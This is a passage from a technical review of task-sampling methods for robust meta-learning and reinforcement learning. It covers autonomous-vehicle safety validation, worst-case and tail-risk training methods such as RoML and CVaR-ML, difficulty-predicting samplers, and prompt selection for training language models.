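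|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three to a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The second is the distance over which about 96 deaths would occur, because the precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of events. The third is the distance at which the fleet has an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating its advantage. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, that distance would be 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 400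 years to cover the 8.8 billion.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, accepts the arithmetic but questions the assumed fleet size. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles already exceed the 161 million in the table for injuries, but fall far short of the 11 billion for deaths. But a company can collect this much evidence only by putting the cars into service, which exposes passengers and other road users to the risk in the meantime. The software also changes during that time, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

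Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticises mileage estimates by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the first row of the table, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with an exact formula. It should also make little difference to the death figures in the other two rows, which each correspond to nearly 100 deaths. It matters more for estimates that assume cars are so safe that hardly any crashes would occur.

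A low overall failure rate can also hide a specific weakness. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* examined agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes and match human performance on average. Searching over maze layouts instead of drawing them at random revealed surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal.

### Searching for failures on purpose

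Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much a directed search can help find failures. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough data for training a failure predictor, so they used data from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often and in related ways. They then tested the final agent in the situations the predictor rated most dangerous.

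For a simulated humanoid robot, random testing needed about 110,000 episodes on average to find one failure, while directed search needed 33. At that rate, a random test of 10,000 episodes would have had only about a 9 per cent chance of finding a failure. For simulated driving, the averages were about 1,000 random episodes and 5 directed ones. In another comparison, 36 of 50 policies never failed under random testing, so those tests could not show which of the 36 was safest.

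The predictor works only if weak and strong agents fail in similar situations. If the final agent fails in a new way, data from earlier agents may direct the search away from that failure. Mei and colleagues' 2026 method reduces this risk by predicting failures from the current policy's own actions, though it uses the predictions to choose training scenarios.

Finding a failure doesn't tell a developer how often it will happen. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, estimate the crash rate by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting for the change:

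1. They build simulated traffic from recordings of ordinary driving. Testing a car in this traffic gives the crash rate they want to estimate, but crashes are very rare.
2. They train the surrounding vehicles to make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. The training uses only moments when a crash is possible, for the reasons given earlier in connection with noisy gradients.
3. They test the car in the more dangerous traffic and record each crash.
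4. They multiply each crash by a weight, which is the probability of the other vehicles' behaviour in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test. The weighted crash rate then has the same expected value as the ordinary one.

In the basic experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in ordinary traffic and once in about 310 tests in the dangerous traffic, so each crash in the dangerous traffic counted, on average, for about a twenty-thousandth of an ordinary one. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but only about 91,000 in the dangerous traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The same dangerous traffic also worked on a second driving model without retraining, and testing was about 1,000 times faster than in ordinary traffic.

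Feng and colleagues found a similar gain at a simulated roundabout, where 3,760 tests replaced 8.9 million. They also used the method to test a real car driving among simulated vehicles on two test tracks.

Gains in other experiments were smaller but still large. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used an adversary to control a moving patch of lava in a small grid world, where the agent failed about four times in 1,000. Their estimate settled after about 550 episodes, compared with 19,300 under random testing. The advantage tends to grow as failures become rarer, because more of the random episodes then contain no failure.

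Accelerated testing can also give false reassurance. In one version of Feng and colleagues' method, the traffic used to collect training data changed its behaviour as it learned. The resulting test underestimated the true crash rate, even though crashes became more frequent during training, an apparent sign of progress. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the traffic's behaviour fixed during data collection.

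The correction in step 4 also requires the test to give some probability to every failure that can happen in use, as Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) state in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. If the simulated traffic never includes a police officer directing cars by hand, the estimate gives such failures zero probability, however many tests the developer runs. Liu and Feng add that inaccurate models of other road users can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

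### Does uniform sampling cause catastrophes?

The introduction to Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper states that uniform sampling "often causes catastrophic failures in risk-sensitive scenarios" because it undersamples critical tasks. Each step from undersampling to catastrophic failure is plausible, but the paper's experiments test only the first, showing that a different sampler improves results on the hardest tasks.

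In one experiment, a model had to tell five categories of image apart after seeing one example of each. Predicted-difficulty sampling raised accuracy on the worst tenth of tasks by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points across six image collections. In meta-learning tests with simulated robots, it raised the worst-10% average return by more than 20 per cent on every benchmark. But a lower return in a benchmark isn't a catastrophe, and none of the experiments involved an accident, measured the consequences of failure or tested a system in public use.

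Tracing a real accident to the sampler would require evidence that the policy failed because it had too little practice at that task, and that the same training with a different sampler would have prevented the failure. An investigator would have to rule out other causes first, as in the earlier example of a car entering a closed road. Saying that such failures happen "often" would also require a count of how many systems trained with uniform sampling have failed in this way. That count would be hard to get from today's robotaxi accidents, because companies such as Waymo and Mobileye already search for hard cases instead of relying on uniform draws.

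The closest evidence comes from Bronstein and colleagues' driving experiments, in which a research planner had fewer simulated collisions after training on harder segments. The evidence supports the claim that uniform sampling can leave a policy with weaknesses that could cause serious harm under the conditions described above, but it doesn't show that this often happens.

### When average performance is the right target

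Average-risk training is the right choice for some systems, even if they do badly on a few tasks. The clearest case is a system whose failure costs add up. If a warehouse robot drops parcels, 100 drops cost about 100 times as much as one, and the total over a year will be close to the average cost per parcel times the number of parcels. The company then has no reason to prefer a robot that drops more parcels overall but spreads its drops more evenly across parcel types.

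When failures make each other worse, their total harm exceeds the sum of their individual harms. One stalled robotaxi is a nuisance, but 1,000 that stall at the same moment could block a city's ambulances. The average number of stalled cars per day doesn't distinguish simultaneous stalls from scattered ones, so the loss would need to include the extra harm from simultaneous failures.

The warehouse example also depends on the robot being able to recover. After dropping a parcel, it can pick up the next one, so good performance later makes up for the mistake. A robot that destroys itself on its tenth trip can't make up for that failure because it has no later trips. In medicine, a hospital can still reasonably compare treatments by their average outcome across patients, even though a patient who dies gains nothing from the successful treatment of others.

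The reward must also include the right penalty for harm. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. With that penalty in the reward, a car that crashes once every 50 million miles has a negative average return, so average-risk training would correctly rate it as worse than no car at all.

That average is hard to measure. A sample of one million miles would have only a 2 per cent chance of containing a crash, and without one the car would look excellent. The company would have the right objective but a poor estimate of it. It could improve the estimate without changing the objective by sampling dangerous situations more often and applying the corrective weights described earlier.

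Public policy on self-driving cars often relies on an average too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues against keeping the cars off the road until they are nearly flawless, partly because cars in widespread use would improve faster. About 32,700 people died on US roads in 2013, so a death rate 10 per cent lower would have meant nearly 3,300 fewer deaths. This reasoning gives every death equal weight, including those caused by mistakes no human driver would make. It also assumes that the cars have a lower death rate, which could take billions of miles of driving to confirm.

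## What changes when hard tasks are sampled more often

An experiment that changes only the sampler measures how far uniform sampling falls short, provided the mean and the average over the worst tasks are considered together. If a new sampler improves results on the worst tasks but lowers the mean, average-risk training was trading performance on those tasks for performance elsewhere. If both rise, uniform sampling fell short even on the mean, which it is meant to optimise, most likely because training ended before the model had learned the hard tasks.

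Researchers have tried four main kinds of sampler.

| Sampler | What goes in | Tasks used for the update | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Losses on a batch of tasks | The single worst task or group | Running all the other tasks |
| Keep the worst part | Losses on a large batch | A fixed share with the highest losses | Running the discarded tasks |
| Shifted sampler | Returns on recent tasks | Every task drawn, mostly hard ones | Control over the tasks and a known task distribution |
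| Predicted difficulty | Past losses and task parameters | Candidates with the highest predicted losses | Training a small extra network |

### Training on the single worst task

The most extreme alternative replaces the mean loss with the maximum, so training seeks the weights θ that minimise max ℓ(τ; θ). Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai did this for MAML in 2020 and called the method TR-MAML. In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared it with ordinary MAML and with their own method, which trains on the worst half of each batch. They describe TR-MAML as picking the worst task in a batch and updating the model on it.

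One comparison used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The model saw one example of each of 20 characters and then had to recognise new examples. The table shows percentage accuracy over three runs.

| Training method | Training alphabets, average | Training alphabets, worst | New alphabets, average | New alphabets, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 99.2 | 33.9 | 67.6 | 49.7 |
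| Worst task | 92.2 | 82.4 | 74.3 | 58.4 |
| Worst half of each batch | 99.6 | 57.9 | 74.6 | 51.0 |

MAML averaged 99.2 per cent accuracy but was wrong two times out of three in one case. Training on the worst task raised accuracy in that case by 48.5 points but lowered the average by 7. On new alphabets, both alternatives beat MAML on average and in the worst case. These differences were much smaller with only five characters to tell apart. MAML then averaged 93.5 per cent on new alphabets, and neither alternative changed that average by more than half a point.

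Training on a group of hard tasks can raise the worst result more than training on the single worst task. On mini-ImageNet, MAML averaged 70.1 per cent accuracy over eight training tasks and scored 48.0 on the worst. TR-MAML, which targets the worst task, raised the worst score to 60.7 but cut the average to 63.2. Training on the worst half of the tasks raised the worst score to 63.4 and kept the average at 70.2. An update on one task ignores what the model could learn from the others, including skills that the worst task also needs. If one task were impossible, the model would train on nothing else.

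Group distributionally robust optimisation is a softer version. It keeps every task or group in the update but gives exponentially more weight to those with higher losses, much as DRATS does with sampling probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it did slightly worse than discarding the easier tasks, and its worst training score on mini-ImageNet was 56.6 per cent.

### Keeping the worst part of a large batch

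Rajeswaran and colleagues' EPOpt, from 2016, runs the policy in many sampled simulators and updates it only on the runs with the lowest returns. Wang and colleagues' 2023 method applies the same idea to meta-learning:

1. The sampler draws a batch of tasks as usual.
2. The algorithm adapts a copy of the model to each task and measures the loss after adaptation.
3. It ranks the tasks and sets a cut-off. With a batch of five and a tail of 60 per cent, it keeps three tasks.
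4. It updates the starting weights on the tasks it kept.

This approximates training on the tail average. The cut-off is estimated from a sampled batch, and Wang and colleagues prove that the method reaches at least a local optimum if that estimate is accurate enough. Larger batches make the estimate more accurate, but in Wang and colleagues' regression tests, enlarging the batch at first lowered the average error and then raised it.

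Those tests used MAML's sine waves, with many easy waves and a few difficult ones for training and the whole range for testing. The model adapted to ten points from each wave. The mean squared error was 0.66 for MAML, 0.77 for TR-MAML, which trains for the worst case, and 0.54 for the tail method, which keeps the worst 30 per cent of each batch. The highest error on any wave was about the same for TR-MAML (1.68) and the tail method (1.70). Wang and colleagues attribute the tail method's improvement on MAML's average to the difference between the training and test waves, so this result doesn't show that uniform sampling over the full range would have done as badly as MAML did here.

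Most of the extra work is running tasks that are then discarded. To update on 20 tasks from the worst 5 per cent, the algorithm must run about 400 and discard 380. Most experiments discard fewer by using a wider tail. Wang and colleagues (2025) drew twice as many tasks as they needed and kept the worse half. Compared with uniform sampling, this raised the running time by 70 per cent on sine waves, 33 per cent on images and 35 per cent for a simulated walking robot. It also used 61 per cent more memory on images. With a real robot, each discarded task would require another physical trial.

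### Ranking runs or ranking tasks

EPOpt ranks single runs, which causes a further problem in reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods make a run more or less likely in proportion to its return minus a reference value, the *baseline*. When the goal is the mean return, the baseline does not change the expected update, so most algorithms use a learned baseline, called a critic, to make the updates less noisy.

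When the goal is to maximise the average return over the worst runs, the cut-off return is the only baseline that gives the right expected update. Suppose the two worst runs in a batch have returns of 2 and 4, and the cut-off is 5. With a baseline of 5, the runs get weights of −3 and −1, so the update makes both less likely. With a baseline of 3, the weights are −1 and +1, so the update makes a return of 4 more likely although it is one of the worst results. According to Greenberg and colleagues, this error can reverse the direction of the update. Designers of such methods have had to either do without a critic or accept biased updates, and Greenberg and colleagues list EPOpt among the methods that accept the bias.

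Ranking tasks by their expected return removes the problem. If the returns of 2 and 4 come from two attempts at the same hard task, the policy should repeat the attempt that returned 4. Greenberg and colleagues prove that, with this ranking, any baseline that does not depend on the policy's weights leaves the expected update correct. Ranking tasks differs from ranking individual runs because the policy affects how likely each run is but not how likely each task is.

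Greenberg and colleagues' method, CVaR-ML, keeps only the worst tasks in each batch. Its expected update is correct, but it did not learn in any of the six versions of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When the robot's mass varied, CVaR-ML's average return on the worst 5% of tasks was 38, compared with 1,072 for the same meta-learning algorithm with uniform sampling. More training steps didn't help. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that discarding 95% of each batch leaves too few tasks for a useful update.

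### Shifting the sampler towards low returns

RoML, the other method by Greenberg and colleagues, changes which tasks the sampler draws and then trains on all of them. It uses the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly fits a probability distribution to the most extreme items in the last sample. For a target of the worst 5%, the control experiments worked as follows:

1. The sampler draws a fifth of the batch from the original task distribution and the rest from an adjustable one, which starts out identical to it.
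2. The algorithm runs the policy on every task and trains on the whole batch.
3. It gives each task a weight equal to its original probability density divided by the density with which the sampler drew it. With these weights, it estimates the cut-off return for the worst 5% of the original distribution.
4. It selects the tasks below that cut-off, or the lowest fifth of the batch if that is a larger group.
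5. It refits the adjustable distribution to the selected tasks, using the same weights, and draws the next batch from it.

The weights in steps 3 and 5 correct the tail estimates for the sampler's oversampling of some tasks. If the sampler draws heavy robots four times as often as the original task distribution would, each one counts a quarter as much in the estimates. Training does not apply this correction, so RoML changes the objective as well as how much the agent trains on each task.

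For robot mass, the adjustable distribution is a beta distribution over the permitted range. It starts uniform, with its mean in the middle of the range. If the mean moves four fifths of the way up, the heaviest tenth of the range receives about 49 per cent of the adjustable draws. When the fixed fifth of draws is included, that share is about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under uniform sampling.

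Except when it is uniform, as at the start, this distribution always has a density that rises towards one end of the range. The sampler therefore can't focus on tasks in the middle, or on very light and very heavy robots at once. The same distribution lets the sampler learn about an infinite range of tasks from a small batch, because when one heavy robot proves difficult, untested robots of similar weight also become more likely to be sampled.

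The variance result described earlier is the theoretical case for RoML. A method that keeps the worst 5% of a uniform batch of 100 tasks learns from about five of them, while a sampler that drew only from that tail would learn from all 100. RoML gets only part of this benefit because it has to estimate where the tail is.

Greenberg and colleagues tested RoML in 12 simulated environments, with 30 training seeds each. They added it to VariBAD in all 12 and to PEARL, another meta-learning method, in six, without retuning either. The average return on the worst 5% of tasks rose in all 18 experiments, while the mean return across all tasks rose in only five. The table shows seven of the 18. "Mass" means the robot's mass varied between half and double its default, and "body" means its head size and damping varied too.

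| Environment and method | Worst 5%, uniform | Worst 5%, RoML | Mean, uniform | Mean, RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mass (VariBAD) | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| HalfCheetah, body (VariBAD) | 835 | 935 | 1,616 | 1,582 |
| Humanoid, mass (VariBAD) | 1,283 | 1,378 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
| Ant, target position (VariBAD) | −500 | −454 | −229 | −224 |
| Ant, body (VariBAD) | 1,365 | 1,368 | 1,476 | 1,472 |
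| HalfCheetah, mass (PEARL) | 1,115 | 1,186 | 1,726 | 1,553 |
| HalfCheetah, body (PEARL) | 800 | 808 | 1,655 | 1,437 |

The effect is consistent in direction but varies widely in size. On HalfCheetah with varying mass, the worst-5% average rose by 17 per cent and the mean rose slightly. On Ant with a varying body, the gain of 3 is smaller than the variation between seeds. Ant had less room to improve, since its worst-5% average under uniform sampling was only 8 per cent below its mean, compared with 31 per cent for HalfCheetah.

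With PEARL, RoML sometimes gave up a lot of average performance for a small gain on the worst tasks. On HalfCheetah with a varying body, it gained 8 points on the worst 5% of tasks and lost 218 on the mean. A designer would prefer that policy only if they cared almost exclusively about the worst tasks.

Some of the improvement came from new behaviour. The humanoid trained with RoML learned to lean forwards when it was heavy, so gravity helped it move.

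The sampler has to update which tasks it favours as the policy learns, because the tasks that are hardest for an untrained policy are a poor guide to what a trained one needs to practise. Greenberg and colleagues also tried a simpler version that tested 100 tasks at the start and drew only from the worst five for the rest of training. Its average on the worst 5% of tasks was about the same as uniform sampling's in one HalfCheetah environment (839 against 835) and lower in three others.

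RoML added no measurable running time, but the designer must be able to choose the training tasks and must know their original distribution. Both conditions hold in a simulator. A list of unrelated tasks has no natural scale along which to shift a distribution, so a method that tracks each task separately, such as DRATS, suits it better.

### Predicting difficulty without running the task

Model Predictive Task Sampling, from the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, looks for hard tasks in a large pool without running the policy on them. It relies on a small network, the *risk predictor*, which estimates the loss from a task's parameters:

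1. After each training step, the algorithm records the parameters of the tasks it used and the model's loss on each. It updates the risk predictor on these records.
2. It draws a pool of candidate tasks at random, for instance twice as many as it needs.
3. The predictor makes several random predictions for each candidate, which give a mean m and a standard deviation s.
4. The algorithm scores each candidate as γ₀m + γ₁s and selects those with the highest scores. The constants γ₀ and γ₁ set the importance of difficulty and of uncertainty.
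5. It trains the model on the selected tasks, which supplies the losses for step 1.

The uncertainty term directs some training to tasks for which the predictor's estimates are uncertain. On sine-wave tasks, giving this term more weight lowered the average error, but removing the difficulty term made the results worse.

The predictor only has to rank tasks correctly, and rankings change slowly if training takes small steps. If one update changes every loss by at most 0.1, two tasks whose losses differ by more than 0.2 can't swap places. Wang and colleagues prove that a version of this holds with high probability when the learning rate is small enough. Tasks with nearly equal losses may still swap, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

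On sine waves, the correlation between predicted and true losses stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 during training, so the predictions accounted for between 16 and 64 per cent of the variation. These figures cover only the tasks the algorithm selected, which are all fairly hard, and this probably makes the correlation lower than it would be over the whole pool. The correlation fell as training went on, and on the lunar lander it dropped from above 0.6 to about 0.3. Wang and colleagues think this is because the selected tasks become less diverse as the model converges, so the predictor has less to learn from.

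Even rough predictions improved on both uniform sampling and the keep-the-worst-half method in the five-category image test described earlier. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst 10% of tasks in six image collections, averaged over ten runs. The first three collections are versions of ImageNet-C.

| Collection | Uniform | Worst half of a double batch | Predicted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
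| ImageNet-CG | 76.87 | 77.47 | 78.16 |
| ImageNet-CI | 80.40 | 80.49 | 80.94 |
| ImageNet-CS | 76.15 | 77.78 | 78.47 |
| ImageNet-A | 76.71 | 77.36 | 77.96 |
| ImageNet-S | 82.58 | 83.87 | 84.88 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.28 | 88.89 | 89.78 |
| Relative running time | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.01 |

The gains over uniform sampling are mostly several times the standard errors, but most of the wrong answers remain. On ImageNet-CS, where the gain was largest, the model still got more than a fifth of the answers wrong on its worst tasks. Average accuracy also rose on every collection, by 0.36 to 1.72 points.

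Surprisingly, predicted difficulty did better than measured difficulty. Wang and colleagues attribute this to broader exploration, since sampling by prediction can draw on more candidates and favours uncertain ones. The two methods therefore differ in more than whether difficulty is predicted or measured. The saving in running time is clearer, as the predictor added 14 per cent on sine waves, where the double batch added 70 per cent, and 1 per cent on images.

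### Keeping the selected tasks apart

A very large pool can make results worse, even though predictions take little compute. On sine waves, this happened when the pool was eight times the size of the training batch. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Fast and Robust*. The ten hardest tasks in a pool of 20 come from the harder half of the range, but the ten hardest in a pool of 640 come from the hardest 1.6 per cent. When difficulty has a single peak, those ten are all nearly the same task. For such cases, Qu and colleagues prove that the probability that the whole batch falls within any fixed small distance of maximum difficulty approaches 1 as the pool grows. A simulated walking robot trained this way lost performance as its sampler settled on a narrow range of target speeds.

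Their method, PDTS, selects the batch as a whole. It looks for the set of tasks that maximises

total predicted loss + γ × total squared distance between tasks,

where γ sets the importance of variety. Suppose there are two places and three candidates at positions 0.98, 0.99 and 0.5 in the range, with predicted losses of 9.8, 9.9 and 5. Choosing by loss alone takes the first two, which are almost identical. The pair at 0.99 and 0.5 has a total loss 4.8 lower, but its squared distance is 0.24 higher, so the algorithm prefers it if γ is above 20. Finding the best set exactly is too slow for large pools, so PDTS uses an approximate search.

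PDTS also replaces the score γ₀m + γ₁s with a single random prediction per task. A task with uncertain difficulty sometimes gets a high prediction and enters the batch, so there is no separate uncertainty term to tune.

With these changes, Qu and colleagues could use a pool 64 times the size of the batch. In three domain-randomisation benchmarks with seven seeds each, PDTS's worst-10% average return was more than 8% higher than uniform sampling's, and on the lunar lander it was 73% higher. PDTS also reached uniform sampling's best overall average return, the measure uniform sampling optimises, 2.4 times as fast on the puck-pushing task and 1.3 times as fast on the lunar lander.

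Qu and colleagues also compared PDTS with RoML and Model Predictive Task Sampling, using PEARL for all three. On HalfCheetah with varying mass, the worst-5% average was 1,118 for PEARL alone, 1,197 with RoML, 1,209 with Model Predictive Task Sampling and 1,296 with PDTS. With a varying body, the averages were 847, 855, 945 and 993, in the same order. RoML's small gain with a varying body agrees with Greenberg and colleagues' own result.

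### Correcting outdated predictions

The risk predictor learns from losses measured before an update, but it chooses tasks for the updated model. Suppose the model has a loss of 10 on the heaviest robots and 8 on medium ones. If the next update trains on the heaviest robots and cuts their loss to 7, the medium ones are now harder, but the predictor still ranks the heaviest first.

Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, analyse this lag in a paper from October 2026. They show that the average prediction error is at most

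(error in fitting the past losses) + LηG,

where L measures how fast the loss can change with the model's weights, η is the step size and G is the largest possible gradient. More data can reduce the error in fitting past losses, but it cannot remove the lag term LηG.

Their predictor, ICRPM, takes the latest batch of tasks with their losses, along with a candidate task, and estimates the model's loss on that candidate after the next update. It trains on the three most recent pairs of consecutive batches, in which the second batch shows what followed the first, and gives older pairs less weight. If ICRPM captures the current trend in the losses, the remaining lag error is proportional to η², so halving the step size η cuts the error to a quarter instead of a half. The analysis assumes that the network can learn the trend and doesn't prove that it will.

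The table shows average returns on the worst 10% of tasks over ten runs. The first three benchmarks are meta-learning and the last two are domain randomisation.

| Benchmark | Uniform | Worst half of a double batch | Model Predictive Task Sampling | ICRPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, target speed | −209.9 | −195.5 | −184.0 | −180.2 |
| Walker, target speed | −34.2 | −26.0 | −27.9 | −1.5 |
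| Reaching arm | −31.1 | −26.5 | −33.2 | −27.8 |
| Lunar lander | 185.5 | 96.8 | 251.8 | 265.8 |
| Ergo robot arm | 70.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 78.3 |

ICRPM beat uniform sampling in all five environments. Judged by the reported standard errors, the difference is clear on HalfCheetah, the lunar lander and the Ergo arm, uncertain on the walker and negligible on the reaching arm. Its improvement over the older predictor is clear on the lunar lander, less clear on the Ergo arm and not clear on the other three. The double batch did badly on the lunar lander, where part of the training range may be impossible to solve.

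Wen and colleagues also ran Model Predictive Task Sampling, for which Wang and colleagues reported gains of more than 20 per cent in their meta-learning tests. In Wen's tests, it gained only about 12 per cent on HalfCheetah and did slightly worse than uniform sampling on the reaching arm.

Further tests on the lunar lander support the lag explanation. The older predictor still did worse than ICRPM when given the same three-step history, but a simpler network that forecast the next losses did better than the older predictor. On the walker, ICRPM took 8 per cent longer than uniform sampling, while the double batch took 34 per cent longer.

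### Choosing prompts for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Each prompt is a task, and an answer usually gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Generating long answers takes a lot of compute, so developers have adopted similar predictors to choose prompts. They usually use them to find prompts the model answers correctly about half the time, rather than the hardest ones.

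The difference comes from the reward. A robot that fails to reach its target speed still gets a higher return for running at half that speed than for falling over, so its failures show it how to improve. With a reward of 0 or 1, all wrong answers look the same, so GRPO, described earlier, needs at least one right and one wrong answer to the same prompt. If the model is right with probability p, the chance that n answers include both is

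1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that eight independent answers include both a success and a failure is 99 per cent for p = 0.5, 57 per cent for p = 0.1 and 8 per cent for p = 0.01. This chance is the same for p and 1 − p, so very easy prompts are as uninformative as very hard ones. The variance of the reward, p(1 − p), is also highest at p = 0.5, and *BOTS* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that prompts near this value produce the largest gradients on average. Uniform sampling spends much of its computation on prompts the model has already mastered or can't yet solve, so less of each batch contributes to learning.

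Samplers for robots are designed to protect performance on the tail, while prompt samplers are designed to raise average accuracy with less computation. Prompt samplers mostly skip a tail prompt, such as one the model solves one time in 100, until training on other prompts has made it easier.

BOTS, the method by Shen and colleagues, keeps a running record of successes and failures for every prompt:

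1. For each prompt, it makes a random guess at the current success rate. The guess varies more when the record contains little evidence.
2. It selects the prompts whose guesses are closest to 0.5, trains on them and adds the new results to their records.
3. For the other prompts, it estimates success from two reference models, one weak and one strong. If the weak model solves a prompt 20 per cent of the time, the strong one solves it 80 per cent of the time, and the current model is halfway between them in ability, the estimate is 50 per cent. The estimate enters the record with less weight than a real result.
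4. It fades old evidence, because the model's ability changes during training.

The estimates in step 3 help most at the start, when few prompts have results of their own. Later, the recorded results are more reliable. Shen and colleagues report that combining the two improved performance and reduced the data needed across several subjects and model sizes.

Wen and colleagues tested ICRPM on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about four billion parameters, on 20,000 puzzles. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved.

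| Training | Standard puzzles | Harder puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Uniform sampling | 73.8 | 51.1 | 62.5 |
| Best earlier predictive method | 73.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| ICRPM | 75.1 | 55.7 | 65.4 |

ICRPM also learned faster than uniform sampling, and its advantage was larger on the harder puzzles (4.6 points compared with 1.3). But uniform sampling alone produced 95 per cent of the total improvement over the untrained model. One of the three earlier predictive methods did slightly worse than uniform sampling, averaging 61.9 per cent.

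## When uniform sampling does as well or better

In several experiments, uniform sampling has matched or beaten samplers that favour hard tasks. The causes differ, and some of them have known remedies.

### Tasks that nobody can solve

In Wang and colleagues' 2025 lunar lander tests, two of the methods that favoured hard tasks had lower average returns than uniform sampling, and their worst-10% averages were the lowest in the comparison. One was the double batch, which here trained on the worst ten of 20 tasks. The other, group distributionally robust optimisation, weighted each task in proportion to exp(0.01 × loss), so a crash that scored 300 points less than a landing counted about 20 times as much.

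Wang and colleagues blame tasks that no policy can solve. Mehta and colleagues report that a task is solvable only if the engine strength is at least 7.5, and this minimum should carry over because both studies vary only engine strength. Unsolvable tasks would then make up 3.5/16, or about 22 per cent, of the training range from 4 to 20. A random draw of 20 tasks would contain 4.4 of them on average. If they always rank among the ten worst tasks, which form the training batch, they would account for 44 per cent of it on average.

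If 22 per cent of tasks are impossible, the worst tenth are all impossible, and the worst-10% average shows only how badly each policy crashes. But in later tests by Wen and colleagues, the predicted-difficulty method had a worst-10% average of 252, above the simulator's usual standard of 200 points for a solved landing. If those tests used the same range of engines, most of the weak engines must have been manageable, and something else must explain why training on the worst half did poorly.

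Avoiding weak engines also doesn't easily explain why Wang and colleagues' own sampler succeeded, because it sampled them more often than strong ones. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, the sampler drew half of each batch at random. For the lander, it chose each batch of ten tasks from a pool of 25. If it kept five at random and took the five hardest of the other 20, about half of the batch would have been impossible, a larger share than under the rule that failed. Any protection against impossible tasks would have to come from the uncertainty term, which had five times the weight of predicted difficulty. An engine that always leads to a crash soon becomes predictable and loses its uncertainty bonus.

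Training a separate lander policy for each weak engine would show which engines make the task impossible. Whatever the result, a sampler that ranks tasks by loss can't distinguish an impossible task from an unlearned one. Suppose an impossible task has a loss of 10 that training can't reduce, and a hard task has a loss of 6 that training could reduce to 1. Ranking by loss selects the impossible task, while ranking by possible improvement (0 against 5) selects the hard one.

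The best achievable loss is usually unknown, so designers use substitutes for it, such as Mei and colleagues' rule-based driver or the failure-rate cut-off in X-WBC. When the tasks in the range are solvable, simple rules can work well. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the Ergo robot arm, training on the worst half of a double-sized batch improved both the average return and the worst-case averages. Mehta and colleagues' lander, whose engine strength ranged from 8 to 20, benefited from more training with weak engines.

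### Too few tasks left to learn from

Concentrating on hard tasks can also fail when every task is solvable. The table shows how far CVaR-ML fell behind in the six versions of HalfCheetah that Greenberg and colleagues tested. It gives average returns on the worst 5% of tasks over 30 seeds. Uniform sampling and RoML both use VariBAD as the meta-learning method. The PAIRED column is for a later comparison.

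| What varied between tasks | Uniform | CVaR-ML | RoML | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | −202 | −897 | −184 | −725 |
| Mass | 1,072 | 38 | 1,259 | 438 |
| Mass, head size and damping | 835 | 76 | 935 | 218 |
| Ten parameters, first set | 1,126 | 120 | 1,227 | 229 |
| Ten parameters, second set | 1,536 | 141 | 1,697 | 354 |
| Ten parameters, third set | 988 | 81 | 999 | 81 |

Discarding 95% of a batch of 20 tasks would leave just one, so each update would follow whatever happened on that task.

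Noise in the ranking may have made matters worse. CVaR-ML is meant to rank tasks by their expected return, which avoids the biased updates described earlier. But in these experiments it estimated each task's return from one sequence of two episodes, so ranking tasks was the same as ranking runs. If luck varies as much as task difficulty does, half of the variance in the estimated returns comes from luck. The algorithm then keeps too many unlucky runs and learns to avoid actions that were reasonable. Several sequences per task would reduce this bias but require more simulation.

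CVaR-ML did work on the slippery-bridge problem, where the target was an even narrower tail, the worst 1% of tasks. But that problem is much simpler than making a robot run, and CVaR-ML still learned more slowly than RoML. On HalfCheetah, RoML had the same objective as CVaR-ML and beat uniform sampling in every version, though by only 11 points in the last. The failure is therefore evidence against discarding most of the batch, but little evidence against training on hard tasks more often. The methods described in the last section, which kept 30 to 60 per cent of each batch, did not collapse in a comparable way on regression and image tasks.

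### Sampling evenly over difficulty

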